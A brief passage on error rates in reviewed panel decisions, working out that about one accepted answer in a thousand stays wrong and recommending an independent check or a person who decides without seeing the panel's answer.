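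If 1% of unanimous answers are wrong and a review catches 90% of those errors, about one accepted answer in a thousand is still wrong. Where an error could cause a loss too large to accept at that rate, the operator should either add a check that fails in a different way from the review, such as a measurement after a document review, or leave the decision to a person who works out the answer without seeing the panel's.
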